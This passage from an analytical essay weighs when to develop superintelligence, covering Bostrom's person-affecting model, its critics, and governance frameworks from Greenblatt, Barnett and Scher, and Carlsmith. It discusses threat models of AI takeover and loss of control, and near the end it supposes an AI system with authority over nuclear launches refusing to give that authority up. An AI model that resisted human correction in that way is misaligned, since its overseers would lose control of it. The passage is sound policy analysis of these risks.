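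Under the rule, safety research could also lead people to launch earlier than is best from an impersonal point of view, which counts future generations. In the example, people who count only themselves and their contemporaries would wait at a risk of 10% but launch at 5%, while someone who counts future generations would still want to wait at 5%. Research that lowers the risk from 10% to 5% therefore makes a launch safer but also more likely to happen soon.

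### When future generations count

Bostrom's best-known earlier work on delay, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), took the impersonal view. He argued that advanced technology could sustain an enormous population of happy people across the reachable universe, so every year of delay prevents a vast number of good lives. But he concluded that standard utilitarians should maximize the chance of eventually reaching that future rather than the speed of reaching it.

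This is because a delay loses only a small part of a very long future, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose civilization could flourish at a constant level for a billion years. A one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total, but one percentage point of extinction risk would lose as much, in expectation, as a delay of ten million years. In the rule above, we can therefore ignore the lost time, and only the risk of other catastrophes limits the wait.

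The two papers are compatible because they answer different moral questions. The 2026 paper leaves the impersonal calculation for future work. Bostrom added in his forum post that finding the best timeline overall would require considering other important factors.

### Growth and the risk worth taking

The economist Charles Jones studied a related trade-off in a 2024 paper that Bostrom summarizes. In Jones's model, AI speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction each year that people run it. A utilitarian planner chooses when to stop running it, rather than how long to wait before taking a one-time risk.

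The best time to stop running AI depends greatly on how quickly extra income loses its value as people become richer. Suppose that AI raises consumption by 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. Running AI for another year is then worthwhile, because it adds 10% to later consumption while the extinction risk is equivalent to losing 6%. It stops being worthwhile once people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

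If doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar, that point comes after 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 33%. If doubling it cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, the point comes after four and a half years, and the total risk is 4%. Both cases assume the same growth rate and the same yearly risk. They differ only in how much extra wealth matters once people are comfortable, which people disagree about.

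Jones found that the planner would accept much more risk if AI also reduced mortality. The benefit would then be extra years of life, the same thing AI puts at risk, instead of extra income, which matters less as people get richer. Bostrom's thresholds are so high for the same reason, since they depend much more on a cure for aging than on economic growth.

### Objections to counting only existing people

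Bostrom's 2026 paper alarmed the mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls its restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom present calculations favoring a rapid launch and then say he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the one that includes future generations for later, especially if misaligned AI might arrive before he completes it.

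Bostrom does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said that it might be one part of a more plausible moral view, and that studying one part at a time is useful in a complicated subject. This is a fair defense of the research but a weaker one of the writing, because the paper states some conclusions without noting that they depend on the person-affecting view. For example, it calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence without adding that this applies only if future people do not count.

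The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit expected people to quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration, despite its disclaimers. Bostrom agreed this was plausible. He stressed in the paper that it does not by itself support any particular policy, because nobody controls the launch date and a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

#### What existing people want

Existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Kulveit pointed out that they also want to live in a world they understand, and want their children to be happy and the world to continue. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. If he is right, a calculation that justifies taking a 20% risk on people's behalf does not reflect their wishes.

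Bostrom replied that concern for children favors a longer wait, but concern for aging parents favors a shorter one. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end should be analyzed, but thought this belonged in a separate analysis of reducing existential risk. Because the paper leaves out this wish, which many existing people have, it does not fully represent even their interests.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on tiny chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably be extinct by now. Bostrom answered that governments act more as if they were trying to benefit current citizens than as if they valued all possible future people equally. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

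Habryka's distinction matters because even a modest concern for the future changes the results a lot. Another commenter reprogrammed Bostrom's basic model and assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. In the case with a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years, while the risk of extinction fell from about 19% to 6%. If people would give up half their life expectancy, every wait was at least 28 years. The method is crude, because people give up the whole 10% or 50% even when further waiting achieves almost nothing. But in the first example, the loss of life expectancy looks small compared with the reduction in extinction risk.

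A defender of Bostrom's approach doubted that most people care strongly about the distant future, because people have fewer children than before and politics is mostly about people now alive. The defender also cited a survey in which participants did not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. This is some evidence against giving future generations equal weight, but it does not show that people give them none.

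#### Consent and fairness

Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree, but he would not require unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. Responding to a similar complaint from Kulveit, Bostrom said that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the trade-offs. The comparison is imperfect because a patient can avoid surgery by refusing it, whereas a launch would expose everyone to its risks, including those who refused.

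One commenter noticed that the model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to certainly killing 97% of people and letting the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would consider the second plan monstrous. Yet someone who cares even slightly about the future has a reason to prefer it to the first, since the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing people in a lottery might be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue. He added that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. Both distinctions are reasonable, but they show that expected years of life are not enough to decide whether a gamble is acceptable.

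#### Other outcomes

The calculation also leaves out the risk that people who control aligned AI will keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death, or keep the new medicine for themselves. Both possibilities reduce the value of launching for most people.

Another critic complained that the paper does not estimate how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom does calculate how such medicine would affect the best pause. In a scenario where superintelligence is already available at a risk of 50%, lowering the death rate to 1 in 1,400 per year lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years. If people also discount the future by 1.5% instead of 3%, it grows to 15 years. He agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but noted that progress has been slow.

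### The rate at which waiting reduces risk

People can disagree about *c* because they disagree about whose interests matter. Once they have settled that, the most important factual question is how quickly waiting makes a launch safer. The table keeps the initial risk at 20% and changes only how long the risk takes to halve.

| Time for the risk to halve | Best wait at a yearly cost of 1% | Best wait at a yearly cost of 0.01% |
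|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5.7 years | 19 years |
| 5 years | 7.9 years | 41 years |
| 10 years | 6.7 years | 71 years |
| 20 years | None | 122 years |
| Never | None | None |

If progress slows and the risk halves every 20 years instead of every 10, a person who counts only existing people should launch now instead of waiting. Someone who counts future generations should wait about 50 years longer. If the risk starts at 40% instead of 20% and halves every five years, both should wait exactly five years longer.

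Governments record the death rate every year, but there is no comparable measure of how much a year of research reduces the risk from superintelligence. We can't infer from the improvement in Anthropic's sandbox tests how much the risk from a much more capable system fell, and the incidents of the same year led the company to raise its own risk estimate. A year of research can therefore make AI safer and also reveal that it was more dangerous than people thought. Someone who sees only the published estimates could easily mistake the second effect for a lack of progress.

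The rate also depends on what people do while they wait. A pause with no safety research might achieve nothing, and one that left secret projects running or built up a large overhang could increase the risk.

Progress may also be uneven, and then the rule for waiting one more year can mislead. Suppose theorists need 20 years to finish their work, and the risk stays at 20% until they succeed and then drops to 2%. In each of the first 19 years, waiting another year seems pointless. But if each year of waiting reduces the value of launching by 1%, waiting the full 20 years is worth about the same as launching now (both are worth 80% of a perfectly safe launch). If each year reduces it by only 0.01%, waiting is much better (98% against 80%). Theory and human enhancement could both progress this way, so seeing no improvement after five years would not by itself show that the next fifteen were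 not worth waiting for.

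## Which conditions favor which strategy

The choice of strategy depends on values and also on circumstances, such as how hard alignment is, how soon transformative AI will arrive and how much restraint governments will support. For example, a company with a six-month lead cannot wait twenty years for a finished theory, even if that might be the best plan in principle. Four frameworks connect these circumstances to strategies, and they disagree partly because they are meant for different people.

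### Alignment difficulty and time remaining

One framework compares three strategies. Under *cooperative development*, many companies and countries keep building AI under safety rules and use each advance to strengthen defenses such as cybersecurity before dangerous systems spread. Under *strategic advantage*, one country or a small alliance races to build aligned transformative AI first, then uses it to keep others from building dangerous systems. A *global moratorium* stops development beyond some level of capability until people can continue safely.

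The framework rates alignment difficulty from 1 to 10. At 1–3, current methods are enough. At 4–7, alignment also needs methods that are still experimental, such as interpretability tools. At 8–10, it needs fundamentally new approaches or is impossible. The table shows roughly which strategy fits each case.

| Alignment difficulty | Under 5 years left | 5–20 years left | Over 20 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
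| Easy (1–3) | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate (4–7) | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Hard (8–10) | Global moratorium | Global moratorium, especially under 10 years | Cooperative development |

If time is short and alignment is easy, the main dangers are misuse and hostile rivals, so a careful country gains by being first. If alignment is hard instead, it hardly matters who is first, because the winner will lose control of its own system. With decades left, cooperation is better even if alignment is hard, because researchers may find safer kinds of AI, and a moratorium that starts too early could use up its political support before the danger arrives. Very fast progress, or technology that favors attackers over defenders, weakens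 the case for cooperation however hard alignment is.

Each cell of the table assumes that we know how hard alignment is and that governments could carry out any of the three strategies. Suppose we are unsure of both, and that cooperative development succeeds 95% of the time if alignment is easy and 10% if it is hard. Suppose also that a moratorium succeeds 90% of the time if it holds but only 20% if it collapses, because it may have slowed the most careful developers and left the world with weaker defenses. If the moratorium has a 50% chance of holding, cooperative development is more likely to succeed only when the chance that alignment is easy exceeds 53%. That threshold falls to 20% if the moratorium has a 10% chance of holding, and rises to 86% if it has a 90% chance.

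These numbers are invented, but they show how two people can agree about alignment and still disagree about a moratorium. The framework's proponents consider a moratorium the safest of the three strategies and the hardest to persuade governments to adopt.

### Political will and lead time

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) orders five plans by how much time each level of support for reducing that risk provides.

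| Plan | Support available | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading company is willing to spend its lead | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Very little |
| E | Almost none | None |

Under Plan C, the company uses the months it has to work on misalignment, then quickly hands further research to AI systems, even if the handover is rough. Under Plan D, the team gets as much safety research as it can from the company's models and prepares for a handover that is at least plausibly safe. Under Plan E, the main task is to build more support. Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

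Although Plan A is the safest, Greenblatt considers both how likely and how dangerous each plan is, and concludes that people should mainly work on improving Plans C and D. This focus gives the staff and leaders of AI companies an unusually important role. The advice is about where extra effort helps most, so someone can follow it and still wish for Plan A.

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a later, much more specific plan of this type. Greenblatt's original Plan A covers any strong international agreement that gains about ten years, while the scenario describes one such agreement year by year. The scenario keeps Greenblatt's lettering but changes some of the plans. Its Plan B is to sabotage Chinese projects to gain time, it has no Plan E, and it adds Plan S, the full stop. Greenblatt's 7% is therefore not an estimate for the scenario. Greenblatt is one of the six writers listed in the *AI 2040 Plan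 A thread*. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that Greenblatt does not expect the scenario's plan to happen but considers it worth promoting because even a partial or badly executed version would help.

### Four futures, one of them acceptable

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. Peter Barnett (not Matthew Barnett, who wrote about an indefinite pause) and Scher both work at MIRI, and Scher helped write its draft agreement. They prefer a future in which the world builds an *off switch*, the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and then halts. In a *US national project*, the American government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. *Light touch* resembles the present, with private companies under little regulation.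 *Threat of sabotage* resembles the mutual deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed.

Barnett and Scher rate the risks of each:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

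"Bad lock-in" means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, for instance under a stable global dictatorship.

Light-touch regulation probably cannot last, because governments will step in once AI matters enough to their armies and economies. Until then, openly released models could help terrorists make biological weapons, which are easier to build than to defend against. A national project must, among other things, keep its lead, keep its technology away from terrorists, avoid war, align its systems and prevent its own leaders from grabbing power. Threatening to sabotage rival projects may stop working if training no longer needs many thousands of chips, because the projects would be harder to find and damage.

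These ratings are the judgments of two people who expect that superintelligence would cause extinction by default if it were built soon. The table compares the danger within each scenario but leaves out the chance of reaching it. A halt gets three "low" ratings partly because the difficulty of implementing it is listed separately as a drawback. The case for the off switch is easier to accept than the case for the halt, since someone who doubts that alignment is hard could still want governments to be able to stop AI development in an emergency.

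### Safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint

Carlsmith separates how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody controls, from how well civilization responds, which people can improve. If *h* is a level of difficulty, the chance of avoiding disaster is

*P*(success) = Σ *P*(*h*) × *P*(success | *h*),

where the sum covers every level. A good policy raises the total as much as possible, and need not guarantee safety in the worst case. For example, preparing for an algorithm that turns old phones into superintelligences might require a highly coercive world government, at great cost in every case where no such algorithm exists. But Carlsmith thinks alignment may well be extremely hard, and objects to plans that amount to dying if it is.

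He compares AI development to an expedition through a dark cave full of toxic slime. The explorers' lamp, which melts the slime, stands for *safety progress*, which raises the limit on how capable an AI system developers can safely build. Their flashlight, which lets them see the slime, stands for *risk evaluation*, which developers use to find that limit and how close they are to it. The explorers also need the self-control not to walk on before they have cleared the way. This stands for *capability restraint*, which keeps developers below the limit. If any of the three is weak, the others have to be stronger.

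Carlsmith also distinguishes two acceptable outcomes, both of which avoid loss of control. "Victory" also brings the main benefits of superintelligence, while "costly non-failure" means giving up some of them. A very long ban could therefore count as an acceptable fallback.

### A hard problem, two years and a six-month lead

Suppose that alignment is hard, transformative AI is two years away and the leader is six months ahead. The timeline and the lead are close to current estimates. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his median forecast for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, and most estimates of the American lead over China are around six months. The difficulty of alignment is much more disputed.

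To apply Carlsmith's factors, we also need to know how much safety work remains. Suppose it will take five years, but capabilities will reach the dangerous level in two. Using the whole six-month lead for safety work would then close only a sixth of the three-year gap.

| Framework | Advice in this case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty and time | Global moratorium | Winning a race is no use if the winner cannot align its system |
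| Greenblatt | Plan C if the leading company is willing; Plan A or B if governments support it | Support determines how much time is available |
| Barnett and Scher | Build the off switch at once, then halt | Every alternative has an unacceptable risk |
| Carlsmith | Much more restraint, with safety research and risk evaluation during the delay | Safety progress alone cannot close a three-year gap in two years |

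All four oppose racing at full speed and favor a delay longer than six months if possible. They differ most over what to do if governments refuse a halt. The table of difficulty and time does not consider feasibility, while Barnett and Scher mainly want researchers to make a halt feasible. Greenblatt has a plan for each level of support, including practical advice that a safety researcher at a company that will not stop can use immediately.

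That advice still depends on who holds the lead. According to the *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, Plan C assumes that a responsible company is ahead and that its leaders would accept major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. If the six months are America's lead over China, a single company has much less time to use. Using all six months would require an agreement between companies or a government order, which moves the case toward Plan B.

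Six months would probably be too short anyway. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart training with a different design. Safety features can also slow training. He thinks alignment will probably take more than a year. Even a decade would probably be too short for human researchers alone, though he finds it plausible that a vast number of aligned AI researchers could finish in a few years.

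A halt also takes time to prepare. Astral Codex Ten estimates that it would take one to two years to prepare the equipment for verifying what data centers are doing. With two years left, governments would have to begin almost immediately or start the halt with cruder checks.

Better news about alignment would affect the frameworks differently. If alignment turned out to be only moderately hard, the recommendation in the table of difficulty and time would change from a moratorium to strategic advantage. Barnett and Scher would have less reason to fear loss of control, but a national project would still carry high risks of war and lock-in.

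### What researchers say about difficulty and delay

Most AI researchers seem to think alignment is harder than other problems in AI, but that doesn't mean they would rate it "hard" on the scale above. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They described the alignment problem and asked how hard it was compared with other problems in AI. Of those who answered this question, 36% chose "harder" and 21% "much harder". Grace and colleagues did not ask whether existing methods would be enough.

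The same survey shows how much wording matters. One group gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Another group gave a median probability of 10% that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The second figure should be lower than the first, because failure to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause that outcome.

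*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts survey medians of 5–10% with the AI Futures Project's 75%. The figures differ partly because the 75% is conditional on development at full speed, while survey respondents could imagine any future they considered likely, including one in which governments intervene.

People who work on AI risk give higher numbers. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger (2021) sent two questions to about 117 of them and received 44 replies. One asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and the median answer was 20%. The other gave the cause as AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, and the median was 30%. Bensinger had predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers would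 put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10%, but only 10 of the 15 technical safety researchers who replied did. The sample was small, many respondents called their numbers unstable, and Bensinger warned that an online discussion or knowing that he worked at MIRI may have influenced some of them.

None of these questions covers how much a year of delay would help, which is what someone choosing between Greenblatt's plans most needs to know. People who favor slow development have described trying to survey the thinkers they most respect about how the chance of success changes with lead time. Individual guesses are a poor substitute for such a survey. If the ten years in Plan A explained the whole fall in Greenblatt's risk estimates from 75% to 7%, the risk would halve about every three years. But Plan A also has far more money, staff and political support than Plan E, so time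 alone must reduce the risk more slowly than that.

### Combining strategies

With so much uncertainty, it is risky to rely on one strategy. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* calls Google's safety plan of April 2025 the best from any frontier company, but lists eight conditions the plan depends on and argues that it fails if any one of them is false. If each condition had a 90% chance of being true and they were independent, the plan would have a 43% chance of working.

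Different people can pursue different strategies at once. Maas, in *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, describes fifteen approaches and tentatively prefers a mixture of those that provide information, keep options open or support the others. If time were extremely short and the prospects for alignment fairly good, Maas would instead prioritize policies specific to advanced AI, along with technical work on aligning the first such system and using it to contain unsafe ones. If alignment were very unlikely to succeed, Maas would prioritize delaying or preventing advanced AI.

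Some strategies work against each other. Helping one country win makes it harder to act as a neutral organizer of an international program. Speaking openly to politicians about superintelligence may build support for a halt, but some strategies depend on keeping the subject quiet.

Strategies can also follow one another. Carlsmith calls the intermediate goals "waystations", and gives MIRI's plan to pause first and then enhance human intelligence as an example. Another route uses AI to make a pause easier to negotiate and monitor. Kokotajlo, answering readers of the AI Futures Project's scenario, doubted that enhancement should be so central. He thought the world could also prepare in other ways over a few decades, such as through better public reasoning or reliable lie detectors.

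Slow development and a full stop both begin with monitoring chips and data centers, so governments could start on one and change to the other. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares doubts that the AI Futures Project's Plan A would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a full stop. He fears they would be more likely to continue despite the warnings. Governments could also move from a full stop to something close to Plan A if the body overseeing the stop began approving carefully tested projects. Either switch requires the agreement to last, and people who have tried such agreements in war games report that the agreements often break down.

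### Choices that are hard to undo

Unlike a pause, the research transparency in Plan A cannot be reversed, because governments cannot withdraw an algorithm once thousands of people have copies. This is a serious drawback because covert projects could still use every published shortcut if the deal fails or leaders switch to a full stop. Secrecy is easier to reverse, since governments can publish later, though they lose outside scrutiny in the meantime.

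A pause is not perfectly reversible either, because the leader may lose its lead and an overhang can make it more dangerous to resume.

Racing first may close off cooperation. A national project gives rivals a reason to start their own, and they may not believe its offer to stop if the offer comes only after it has fallen behind or discovered that alignment is hard. Suppose that starting with a race succeeds 95% of the time if alignment is easy but only 20% if it is hard, because few rivals will then agree to a moratorium. Suppose also that starting with restraint succeeds 85% of the time if alignment is easy and 60% if it is hard. Under these assumptions, racing is better only if the chance that alignment is easy exceeds 80%. At even odds, restraint succeeds about 73% of the time and racing about 58%.

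The hardest choice to reverse would be giving AI systems authority over people. Astral Codex Ten explains that in Plan A, once governments are very certain their AI systems are aligned, they let those systems make the final decision on matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while humans continue to set ordinary policy. This would protect the world from coups and broken treaties, but a system that can refuse a launch order could also refuse to give up its authority.

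### Nobody chooses for everyone

Frameworks like these can obscure the fact that companies, governments and researchers choose separately, and that each controls only part of the result. A company cannot impose a global moratorium, and a president who wants one still needs other countries to accept it.

Agreement about the facts would not remove this problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models companies that compete for a prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe, and they race even though they know the danger. If the risk at full speed is 75%, a racing company accepts a month's delay only if it cuts the hazard by at least 8.3%. Under a common rule for all companies, a cut of about 0.25% would be enough. The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 5.8%, or to 3.8% if the risk at full speed is only 25%. These percentages depend on assumed inputs,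 including how productive safety research is.

The objection applies least to Greenblatt, whose plans start from what other people are willing to do. Carlsmith also allows for many developers, each with its own limit on what it can build safely, and notes that one careless developer can undo the others' caution. The objection applies most to the table of difficulty and time, which has "global moratorium" as the answer in a cell even though no reader can choose it.

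Politicians may also choose a strategy for reasons that none of the frameworks include. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that presidential candidates would ever connect AI policy with a deal with China. The commenter thought they might compete to offer the simplest response to public anger at AI companies, and that this would be a government takeover. A takeover could be the first step toward a halt or a national project, depending on who was in office.
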